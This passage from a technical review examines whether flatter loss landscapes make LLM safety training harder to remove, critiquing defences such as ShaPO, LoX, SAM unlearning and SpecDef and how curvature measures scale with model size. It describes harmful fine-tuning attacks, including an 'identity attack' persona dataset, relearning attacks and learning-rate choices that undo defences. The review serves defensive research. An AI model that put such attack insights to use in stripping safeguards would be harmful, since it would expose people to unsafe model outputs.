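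Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ is low when the model favors the safer of two responses. To choose $\mathcal{S}$, they train a linear classifier to tell safe responses from unsafe ones using the model's final-layer activations, then select the 1% of neurons whose outgoing weights line up best with the classifier's direction. In their measurements, fewer than 0.5% of neurons accounted for over 80% of the worst-case rise in the loss.

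The most informative experiment trains LLaMA-3-8B with direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard way to learn from pairs of responses, and varies only where SAM is applied. These attack success rates (ASR) come from one of two automatic judges.

| Weights that SAM perturbs | ASR on the training benchmark | Average ASR on four other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 28.8% |
| Random neurons | 26.9% | 28.6% |
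| All weights | 25.6% | 26.8% |
| Selected neurons | 27.3% | 26.3% |

Selecting the neurons lowered the attack success rate (ASR) on unfamiliar benchmarks by 2.5 points. In the main results, ASR on the training benchmark fell from 26.6% with DPO to 2.8% with ShaPO. Most of that drop seems to come from a better training objective, Dr.DPO, which reached 4.4% without any control of flatness.

The top Hessian eigenvalue was 25.2 for the original model, 15.0 after DPO, 9.5 after Dr.DPO and 6.2 after ShaPO. Yang and colleagues link this fall to the improvement in safety. But neither DPO nor Dr.DPO aims to reduce curvature, so lower curvature could result from learning the preferences better. The raw eigenvalue also depends on the scale of the weights.

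They also derive an approximate radius within which changes to the weights should leave the model safe:

$$\delta\lesssim\sqrt{\frac{2\,(\tau-\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta))}{\lambda_{\max}(H_{\mathcal S})}},$$

where $\tau$ is the highest loss that still counts as safe and $H_{\mathcal S}$ is the Hessian for the selected weights. Reducing the eigenvalue from 15.0 to 6.2 would make this radius about 1.5 times as large, if the loss stayed the same. But the formula covers only changes to the selected weights, while fine-tuning can change any of them.

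The ShaPO experiments test models on unfamiliar harmful prompts and test safety training with mislabelled preferences. The results are modest evidence that flattening helps input robustness. The experiments don't test training robustness, because none of them fine-tunes a finished model on new data to see whether its safety survives.

### Unlearning with SAM

*Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (Fan et al., 2025) reports that SAM made removed knowledge harder to relearn. Relearning changes the model's weights, so Fan and colleagues trained the model so that the knowledge would stay removed even after the worst small change to those weights. They combined SAM with negative preference optimization (NPO), which lowers the probability of answers the model should forget.

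In the SpecDef paper, Rosati and colleagues compared NPO with and without SAM on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the same 60% target on hazardous-biology questions. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the number of steps over three runs.

| Learning rate | NPO | NPO with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | Only 50.6% after 510 steps | Only 45.6% after 510 steps |
| 0.000005 | 66 ± 11 | 73 ± 11 |
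| 0.000008 | 46 ± 11 | 46 ± 5 |
| 0.00001 | 40 | 43 ± 5 |
| 0.00003 | 46 ± 25 | 63 ± 11 |

The differences are small, given that the experiment checked accuracy only every ten steps. At a learning rate of 0.000005, for instance, the SAM models needed a total of 20 more steps over three runs. The gap is larger at the highest rate, but the plain NPO runs varied a lot there. An attacker who used the best rate for each model would need about 40 steps without SAM and 43 with it.

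SAM's advantage is clearest at the lowest learning rate, at about five points of accuracy after 510 steps, so SAM may slow relearning when the learning rate is low. Three runs can't rule out a small benefit at the other rates, but they give little support to the claim that flatter unlearning is much more durable. TAR, a defence that simulates attacks during training, needed 66 steps even at its worst learning rate.

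### Moving further into the safe region

Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, made models more durable without any extra training. They start from the difference between a model's weights before and after safety training, which AsFT also uses as its alignment direction. For each weight matrix, they split this difference into components of decreasing size and enlarge the top $k$:

$$W_{\text{LoX}}=W_{\text{base}}+\Delta W_{\text{align}}+\alpha\,\mathrm{Proj}_k(\Delta W_{\text{align}}).$$

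They choose the smallest $k$ that reproduces the safety-trained model's ASR to within one percentage point. Six components were enough for a Llama-2-7B model trained on 65,600 preference examples. With $\alpha=1.25$, those components become 2.25 times their original size.

The table gives ASR after fine-tuning, first without LoX and then with it. The identity attack uses ten examples that train the model to adopt an obedient persona.

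| Fine-tuning data | Llama 2, 65,600 safety examples | Llama 2, 22,500 safety examples | Mistral, 65,600 safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 11%, then 0% | 47%, then 13% | 22%, then 10% |
| Alpaca | 32%, then 9% | 69%, then 56% | 69%, then 66% |
| Identity attack | 84.3%, then 42.3% | 69.3%, then 81.3% | 36.6%, then 3.3% |

After fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples, LoX cut the first model's ASR from 63% to 9%. The gains were usually large, but LoX made the less thoroughly trained Llama model more vulnerable to the identity attack. It also didn't protect consistently when Perin and colleagues fine-tuned on maths problems at a learning rate of 0.0001, where the edited model did as badly as the original after one pass and after six, and worse after two.

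Perin and colleagues attribute LoX's success to flatness. They plotted attack success rate in a plane containing the LoX direction and an average fine-tuning direction. The original model lay in a narrow safe region, and LoX moved it to a wider one, where the same fine-tuning no longer made it unsafe.

The plots also fit a simpler explanation, in which LoX strengthens refusals and fine-tuning has more to undo. Let $m$ be the log-odds that a model refuses, and suppose fine-tuning lowers $m$ by 3. A model that starts at $m=2$ ends at −1 and usually complies. If LoX multiplies the starting $m$ by 2.25, the model starts at 4.5 and ends at 1.5, so it usually refuses. The same change to the weights lowers $m$ equally in both models. But the curvature of the safety loss, $\log(1+e^{-m})$, is 0.105 at $m=2$ and 0.011 at $m=4.5$. The second model would score as about ten times flatter, even though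 it is safer only because its $m$ started higher.

### Training with noise

Chen and colleagues propose enlarging the basin directly by training a model to withstand Gaussian noise on its weights. At a minimum of the loss, this amounts to penalizing the Hessian trace.

They report that basins are easy to enlarge during pre-training, a model's first round of training. They also report that training for robustness to noise reduces catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a model learns new ones. This is evidence that changing the loss landscape around a model's weights can affect later training.

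They go further and treat the damage from Gaussian noise as an upper bound on the damage from benign fine-tuning. But they use "benign" only for data similar to what the model saw in earlier training. They don't count Alpaca, so the bound doesn't cover many of the harmless datasets that customers would use.

For harmful fine-tuning, they rely on the guarantee for models that receive fresh noise before use. Enlarging the basin would extend the guaranteed distance, which is currently much shorter than the distance the model moved in their own harmful fine-tuning run.

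Training with noise of a fixed size could also reward rescaling that makes weights larger and normalization gains smaller. Weight decay discourages this, but anyone who tests the method should check how much of the basin's added width comes from larger weights.

### What else the methods change

All these methods change both the function a model computes and the geometry around its weights. Antibody trains on additional data, ShaPO changes which responses the model prefers, and LoX enlarges the effect of safety training. If one of them makes a model's safety harder to remove, the cause could be the new function rather than the geometry.

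SAM also does more than find flat points. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, studied simple networks in which some of the flattest solutions generalize badly, and found that in some cases SAM still reached solutions that generalized well. Flatness alone can't explain that success, since the bad solutions were just as flat. A benefit from SAM in safety training could likewise come from the route it takes through weight space.

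How much safety a model loses also depends on the fine-tuning settings. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that choosing a better learning rate, batch size and number of gradient steps reduced unsafe responses from 16% to about 5%, with little loss of usefulness. These changes didn't alter the starting model or its flatness. A defence that looks good at one setting may therefore be solving a problem that a developer could mostly avoid by choosing better settings. Better settings do little to protect open-weight models, because an attacker will choose ones that damage safety.

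### Flat or sharp?

Antibody, ShaPO and SAM unlearning all treat flatness as protection. The theory of convergence rates, which describes how fast an optimizer can reach its goal, suggests the opposite. If a convex loss has curvature of at most $L$, the best general method that uses only gradients is guaranteed to come within $\epsilon$ of the minimum after about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2L\,\|\theta_0-\theta_*\|^2}{\epsilon}}$$

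steps, where $\theta_0$ is the starting point and $\theta_*$ the minimum. A flatter loss has a smaller $L$ and allows larger steps, so training can be faster. For this reason, Rosati and colleagues think that simply flattening the landscape is unlikely to stop an attacker, and SpecDef sharpens it instead.

Part of the disagreement disappears once we specify which loss we mean, as it did for SpecDef and the safety basin. Suppose a model refuses with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-m})$ and otherwise complies. Its safety loss is $-\log p$ and its harmful-data loss is $-\log(1-p)$. The table gives the slope and curvature of each loss with respect to $m$.

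| Probability of refusal | Slope of the safety loss | Slope of the harmful-data loss | Curvature of either loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |

As the model becomes more confident in its refusals, its safety loss gets flatter, but its loss on harmful data gets steeper. An attacker trains on the harmful data, so a flat safety loss, such as ShaPO's, needn't slow the attack.

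This doesn't resolve the conflict between Antibody and convergence-rate theory, because both are about the loss on harmful data. For that loss, the result depends on whether the attacker can change the learning rate. Suppose harmful training moves a weight $w$ from 0 towards 1 under the loss $\tfrac12k(w-1)^2$, and the model becomes unsafe at $w=\tfrac12$. The same loss also curves in another direction, and the steepest curvature limits the learning rate.

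| Curvature $k$ in the harmful direction | Curvature in the other direction | Steps at a learning rate of 0.01 | Steps at the highest stable rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 69 | 35 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 693 | 35 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 693 | 347 |

In the second row, the whole landscape is ten times flatter. This slows an attacker who keeps the old learning rate, but raising the rate makes up for it. In the third row, only the harmful direction is flatter, and the steep direction stops the attacker from raising the rate to compensate. But this protection depends on the attacker using plain gradient descent, since an optimizer with a separate learning rate for each weight could avoid it.

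Antibody's setting is closer to a fixed learning rate, because the company chooses the rate and the customer supplies only data. Flattening the loss on harmful data makes sense there, but less so for open weights, where the attacker chooses the rate and can also leave out Antibody's reweighting of examples.

Rosati and colleagues suspect that several existing defences work like the third row. The defended models' weight matrices stretch their inputs about as much as the undefended model's do, so these defences haven't made the whole loss landscape sharper. But when NPO and two other defences resisted training, the gradients became very small and the loss stopped changing. On this view, the defences flatten the loss landscape only for the harmful task, and an attacker could undo this by sharpening the model.

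### The missing control

To test whether flatness itself matters, an experimenter would have to change it while keeping the model's function fixed. Rosati and colleagues came close to this. They applied a mild version of SpecDef, with a multiplier of only 10, to 20 layers of each defended model and measured relearning again. The final column, from their earlier comparison, shows the results of raising the learning rate without sharpening the model.

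| Defence | Steps before sharpening | Steps after sharpening | Steps without sharpening at a learning rate of 0.000005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | Target not reached in 510 | 73 | 66 |
| NPO with SAM | Target not reached in 510 | 70 | 73 |
| RMU | Target not reached in 510 | 23 | 40 |
| RepNoise | Target not reached in 510 | 26 | 40 |

The defended models became much easier to retrain although their outputs hadn't changed. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the defences had relied on fragile flatness. But the last column suggests that the original runs may simply have been too slow. The results before sharpening closely match those at the lowest learning rate in the earlier comparison, and raising the rate fivefold helped about as much as sharpening did. Sharpening also cut the retraining of an undefended Llama model from 100 steps to 20.

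The experiment also doesn't include a flatness score for each model before and after the change, so we can't tell whether any score would have predicted the result. The later experiments by Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, who rescaled queries against keys, have the same limitation.

A full control would compare a model trained for flatness with an ordinary one from the same starting point:

1. Measure the flatness score of both models, and count the steps needed to remove their safety over a wide range of learning rates.
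2. Rescale the flat model until its score matches the ordinary model's, and check that its answers haven't changed.
3. Fine-tune the rescaled model over the same range of learning rates.

Sharpening the flat model is easier than flattening the ordinary one, because rescaling can lower sharpness only so far. If the flat model loses its advantage after rescaling, the geometry probably contributed to its durability. If it keeps the advantage, the cause is more likely the function it computes, or some feature of the geometry that the sharpness score doesn't capture.

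The experimenter should repeat the test with several rescalings that produce the same score. Two rescaled versions of the model could have equal overall curvature but different curvature in the directions that matter for harmful training. If the durability of their safety differs widely, the score can't determine it.

Antibody would be convenient to test first, because it stores its safety training in LoRA factors. One test could multiply one factor by 10 and divide the other by 10, which leaves the model's answers the same but changes the gradients that the flatness penalty was meant to shrink. A second test could merge the factors into the main weights and fine-tune with a fresh pair, as the Vaccine defence does. Each fine-tuning run in the default setting takes about half an hour on a single A100 GPU.

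## How the measures behave as models grow

Most tests of flatness and safety use models with about 7 or 8 billion weights. To apply their results to a much larger model, we need to know how scores compare across model sizes. Raw flatness scores mostly aren't comparable, because the number of weights and their typical magnitude affect the score even when safety training worked equally well.

### Wider basins in larger models

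Peng and colleagues plotted the safety landscapes of Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-2-13B-chat and found that the larger model had a wider basin. They think this fits the intuition that a wider basin is more robust, and they suggest wide basins as a goal for future training. But they compared only one pair of models, and they didn't fine-tune the larger one to test whether its refusals lasted longer.

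Chen and colleagues compared six sizes of Qwen2.5. The model with 0.5 billion weights had no real basin, the 7B model had a clear one, and the 32B model's was nearly twice as wide as that. They conclude that larger models are more robust to fine-tuning and jailbreaks. That conclusion relies on their guarantee for models that receive random noise. Doubling the width of the 7B model's basin would double the guaranteed distance, but only to about a ninth of the distance that their harmful fine-tuning run moved the model.

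The basins for mathematics, coding and general knowledge also grew with model size. Whatever widens them therefore isn't specific to safety training.

### The cost of a random step

Part of the explanation may be geometric. Springer and colleagues prove that a small step of length $\eta$ in a random direction costs on average

$$\frac{\eta^2\,\mathrm{tr}(F)}{2n},$$

where $F$ is the Fisher matrix for a safety skill and $n$ is the number of weights. The step spreads its squared length evenly over $n$ perpendicular directions, so each direction gets $\eta^2/n$ on average. If the trace stays the same, a model with four times as many weights loses a quarter as much safety, and can tolerate a random step twice as long.

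Peng and colleagues scale the step to the weights, which changes the result. A step of relative size $\alpha$ has length $\alpha\|\theta\|$, and $\|\theta\|^2$ is $n$ times the mean squared weight $\overline{\theta^2}$. Substituting this for $\eta^2$ cancels $n$:

$$\tfrac12\,\alpha^2\;\overline{\theta^2}\;\mathrm{tr}(F).$$

When the experimenter scales the noise separately for each layer, its total effect is the sum of such terms, one per layer. Chen and colleagues instead add noise of the same standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight, and its total effect is $\tfrac12\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(F)$.

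This example compares two invented models. The small one has 7 billion weights, a mean squared weight of 0.0004 and a Fisher trace of 10,000. The large one is twice as wide, so it has 28 billion weights. We assume its mean squared weight is half the small model's, as it would be under a common rule for choosing starting weights. The table gives the average loss of safety for three possible traces of the large model.

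| Random step | Small model | Large model, trace 10,000 | Large model, trace 20,000 | Large model, trace 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total length of 167 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Noise of 0.002 on every weight | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| A tenth of the weights' norm | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Basin width is inversely proportional to the square root of the loss increase. If the large model's trace is 10,000, its basin is twice as wide as the small model's when we fix the perturbation's total length, equally wide when we fix the noise per weight, and 1.4 times as wide when we scale the noise to the weights. If its trace is 20,000, its basin is wider than the small model's by the first measure and narrower by the second.

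Llama-2-13B's layers are 1.25 times as wide as Llama-2-7B's. If its mean squared weight is smaller by the same factor and the two models have the same trace, its basin would be about 12% wider even with no improvement in safety training. Peng and colleagues don't report the quantities needed to check whether this explains the difference they saw.

The number of weights can't directly explain the Qwen result, because it doesn't appear in the formula for fixed noise per weight. In the quadratic approximation, a basin twice as wide requires a quarter of the trace, or a model that can lose four times as much before it fails. This approximation is only a rough guide, since the edge of a basin can be far from the original weights. The larger model may have been more confident in its answers. Its weights may also have had a different scale, which an experimenter could check by repeating the test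 with noise scaled to each matrix.

Models that use only some of their weights for each token complicate the comparison further. OpenAI's open model with 120 billion weights uses about 5 billion per token. If we spread a step of fixed length evenly over all its weights, only about 4% of the squared length falls on weights that affect a given token. The model could look flat mainly because most of the step falls on weights the token doesn't use.

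### Wider basins and fine-tuning

Springer and colleagues present their theorem as an account of why fine-tuning might be harmless, then reject that account because real updates aren't random. They cite a pruning experiment in which removing a selected 3% of the weights destroyed a model's safety, while removing a random 3% had almost no effect. Adding dimensions weakens the effect of a random step, but not of a step that training has aimed at the sensitive weights.

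Chen and colleagues give a separate argument that size should help. In theory, as a network becomes infinitely wide, the distance its weights must move to learn a new task becomes very small compared with the size of the starting weights. If basins also keep growing, fine-tuning should eventually stay inside them. They acknowledge that current models haven't reached this point.

A shorter move in weight space doesn't necessarily mean a smaller change in behaviour. In the two-weight network $f(x)=w_1w_2x$, raising the slope from 1 to 1.1 takes a move of about 0.07 from $(1,\,1)$ but only 0.01 from $(10,\,0.1)$, because the output is more sensitive to the weights at the second point. Large models might need only small updates for the same reason, in which case a small update could still damage refusals.

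Chen and colleagues also tested basin width at a fixed model size. They trained a language model with 127 million weights in several ways, added random noise to the weights, and measured the loss on the kind of text used in the original training. They then fine-tuned the model, without the noise, on other data. They report that resistance to noise consistently predicts less forgetting, but their results include an exception. The table gives the loss on the original kind of text at the strongest noise and the longest fine-tuning distance they tested.

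| Training method | After random noise | After fine-tuning on maths | After fine-tuning on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 7.41 | 7.64 | 8.07 |
| Mild continuous dropout | 4.97 | 11.79 | 11.72 |
| Strong SAM | 5.01 | 5.88 | 5.55 |
| Gaussian noise on the weights | 3.52 | 4.57 | 5.18 |

The model trained with mild dropout (random noise on its internal signals) withstood noise added to its weights much better than the AdamW model, but it forgot far more during fine-tuning. The model trained with strong SAM had almost the same resistance to weight noise as the dropout model, but about half the loss after fine-tuning. So even among models of the same size, a wider basin doesn't reliably mean more durable abilities. None of these runs measured refusals.

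### Eigenvalues, width and depth

A small network shows why there is no single rule for how the largest eigenvalue grows with width. Let the network have $M$ hidden units and a fixed input of 1, with output

$$f=\sum_{j=1}^{M}a_jw_j.$$

Suppose the incoming weights $w_j$ have typical size 1 and the outgoing weights $a_j$ have typical size $1/\sqrt M$, which keeps the output at a moderate size. If the output has random noise of variance 1, the only nonzero Fisher eigenvalue is

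$$\sum_j w_j^2+\sum_j a_j^2\approx M+1.$$

Doubling the width therefore roughly doubles the eigenvalue. But we could store $\sqrt M\,a_j$ instead of $a_j$ and have the network divide by $\sqrt M$. This change of coordinates leaves the function the same, but the top eigenvalue is now about 2 at every width. Noise scaled to each layer's norm raises the loss by about $\alpha^2$ on average under both conventions, regardless of width.

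Depth can have a similar effect. A chain that multiplies together $L$ weights, each equal to 1, has a top eigenvalue of $L$, so a chain of 80 weights is 2.5 times as sharp as a chain of 32. Transformers have normalization and connections that skip layers, so their sharpness may grow differently with depth.

Training then changes these starting values. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, describe how sharpness usually rises during training until it reaches the limit of stability, then stays near it. For Adam with learning rate $\eta$, momentum setting $\beta_1$ and weight decay $\gamma$, that limit is

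$$\Big(\frac2\eta-\gamma\Big)\frac{1+\beta_1}{1-\beta_1}.$$

The limit on the top eigenvalue applies to the Hessian corrected for Adam's different step sizes. With the common setting $\beta_1=0.9$ and negligible weight decay, the limit is about 127,000 at a learning rate of 0.0003 and 253,000 at 0.00015. Developers often use lower learning rates for larger models, so a larger model can have a higher top eigenvalue only because its learning rate is lower.

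Batch size also matters. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, trained a language model with 150 million weights using batches of 1, 64 and 1,024 sequences. Training ran close to a stability limit in each case. Random variation between batches set the limit for small and medium batches, while the ordinary curvature limit applied to large ones. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) describes a related trade-off in which noisier training tends to reach wider basins and less noisy training tends to reach deeper ones with lower loss. A difference in width between two model sizes could come from any of these settings.

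### Curvature measurements on large models

Researchers can now measure some kinds of curvature in very large models. Kalra and colleagues calculate critical sharpness, which is 2 divided by the smallest learning rate at which the next training step would raise the loss. They find that learning rate by trying steps of different lengths in the same direction, which usually takes five or six forward passes. Using public checkpoints of OLMo-2, they found that sharpness still rises during training in models with up to 7 billion weights.

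*HessFormer* (Granziol, 2025) estimated the Hessian spectrum of a DeepSeek model with 70 billion weights. The most negative eigenvalue estimates were about −82,000 on Wikipedia text and −72,000 on news. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) extended the method to OpenAI's 120-billion-weight model and also found very large negative eigenvalues. Both studies used only about ten steps of the Lanczos algorithm, which finds the extreme eigenvalues first and gives a rough picture of the rest.

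Negative Hessian eigenvalues mean the model isn't at a minimum of the loss on that text, so formulas that assume the Hessian is taken at a minimum don't apply directly. The Fisher matrix avoids this problem because its eigenvalues are never negative.

These measurements don't show how the top eigenvalue changes with model size, because the models had different training recipes and the researchers used different texts and sample sizes. Granziol and Juarev report that curvature statistics become more stable with scale, based partly on Pythia models with 160 million and 1.4 billion weights. They mean that the estimated spectrum depends less on the numerical settings, which isn't evidence that larger models are flatter.

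Kalra and colleagues' method could be useful for safety because it also works when one loss determines the step and another measures its effect. They take a step that fine-tuning would make and measure how long it can be before the loss on the original training data starts to rise. An evaluator could measure a loss on refusals instead, and find the longest fine-tuning step that keeps the increase below a chosen limit. The limit is needed because the refusal loss might start rising immediately. This would test only one step at a time, but in the direction that training takes.

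### Fisher estimates and the LLC

The full Fisher matrix for a model with 7 billion weights has about $5\times10^{19}$ entries, far too many to store. Springer and colleagues estimate it separately for each weight matrix, and each estimate, projected to 4,096 dimensions, has only about 17 million entries.

Treating parts of the model separately can cause large errors. Granziol and Juarev split a 0.6-billion-weight Qwen model into its 28 layers and calculated the Hessian's effect on a random direction with and without interactions between layers. Leaving out the interactions gave an average relative error of 94%, and the cosine between the two results was 0.31. For a coding model with 1.3 billion weights, the error was 121% and the average cosine was close to zero. They computed the Hessian on ordinary text and code, so the error for a Fisher matrix on refusals could differ.

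These interactions don't affect the trace, which is the sum of the diagonal entries, so separate estimates still work for the average effect of random noise. Those estimates are less reliable for the Overlap Score, which depends on one particular weight change. Projection could also become a bigger problem in larger models, because its error depends on the number of projected dimensions (4,096), while the true overlap between unrelated directions usually shrinks as matrices grow. Keeping the same accuracy might therefore require more dimensions.

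Estimates of the local learning coefficient (LLC), which describes how fast the low-loss region shrinks, have a different problem, which is that their accuracy can be checked directly only where the exact value is known. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, tested the standard sampling method on deep linear networks, where theory supplies that value, and the estimates closely matched it for networks with up to 100 million weights. Researchers have also applied the method to transformers, but no exact value is known for them.

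The estimates also require tuning. Furman and Lau chose the step size, the number of steps and the strength of the pull towards the starting point to suit each set of experiments. In a separate test, they rescaled small ReLU networks over eight orders of magnitude and got nearly the same LLC each time, but they set the sampler's step sizes by hand to match the rescaling. In a trained language model, the sampler would have to adapt its step sizes as it ran.

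Even exact LLCs aren't directly comparable across model sizes. If the loss curves upwards in every direction, the LLC is half the number of weights, or 3.5 billion for a 7-billion-weight model and 14 billion for a 28-billion-weight model. The larger model looks sharper by this measure, although it might have the wider basin under random noise.

### The cost of testing outputs

The computation needed for a fixed output test grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights used per token. Generating text takes about two operations per weight per token, so VISAGE's 4,800 responses, at 200 tokens each, would take about $1.3\times10^{16}$ operations for a 7-billion-weight model. TamperBench uses 360 fine-tuning runs per model, which would take about $3.6\times10^{18}$ operations if each run needed $10^{16}$.

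For a model with 700 billion weights that uses all of them for every token, both figures would be a hundred times as large. But training such a model on 10 trillion tokens would take about $4\times10^{25}$ operations, over 100,000 times as many as the fine-tuning tests, so the developer could easily run these tests. Outside researchers might not have enough memory, since full fine-tuning with Adam commonly needs about 16 bytes per weight, or 11 terabytes for this model. LoRA needs much less memory but doesn't test full fine-tuning.

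Output tests don't always require access to the weights. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service. Peng and colleagues cite another experiment that used the service to remove GPT-4's safety protections with 340 examples and a 95% success rate. An outsider couldn't have calculated VISAGE or a Fisher matrix for either model.

### The largest models tested

These appear to be the largest models in published safety tests of each measure.

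| Measure | Largest model | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Safety landscape | Llama-2-13B-chat | 13 billion |
| $\sigma$-basin | Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion |
| Longest safe step in a harmful direction | Gemma-2-9B | 9 billion |
| Top Hessian or Fisher eigenvalues for safety | Llama 3 and 3.1 | 8 billion |
| Overlap Score | LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct | 3 billion |
| Per-token divergence | Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B | About 7 billion |
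| Number of steps needed to remove safeguards | GPT-OSS-20B | 20 billion |
| Harmful answers after fine-tuning | GPT-4 | Not published |
| LLC and symmetry-corrected sharpness | No safety test found | None |

Granziol noted in 2025 that the best open models already had hundreds of billions of weights. A model with 400 billion weights is more than ten times as large as the one in the largest $\sigma$-basin test and fifty times as large as the one in the Fisher tests on refusals. The gap for the strongest closed models is unknown, because developers mostly don't publish the sizes of those models.

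Granziol and Juarev have already estimated a Hessian spectrum at 120 billion weights, so computation alone doesn't explain the gap. They used the loss on ordinary text, but the same method could use a loss on refusals. A more useful first experiment would be to fine-tune all six Qwen2.5 models on the same harmful data, tuning the learning rate for each size, and count the steps until each one stops refusing. Comparing those counts with basin widths under both fixed and scaled noise would show whether the wider basins of larger models protect them at all.
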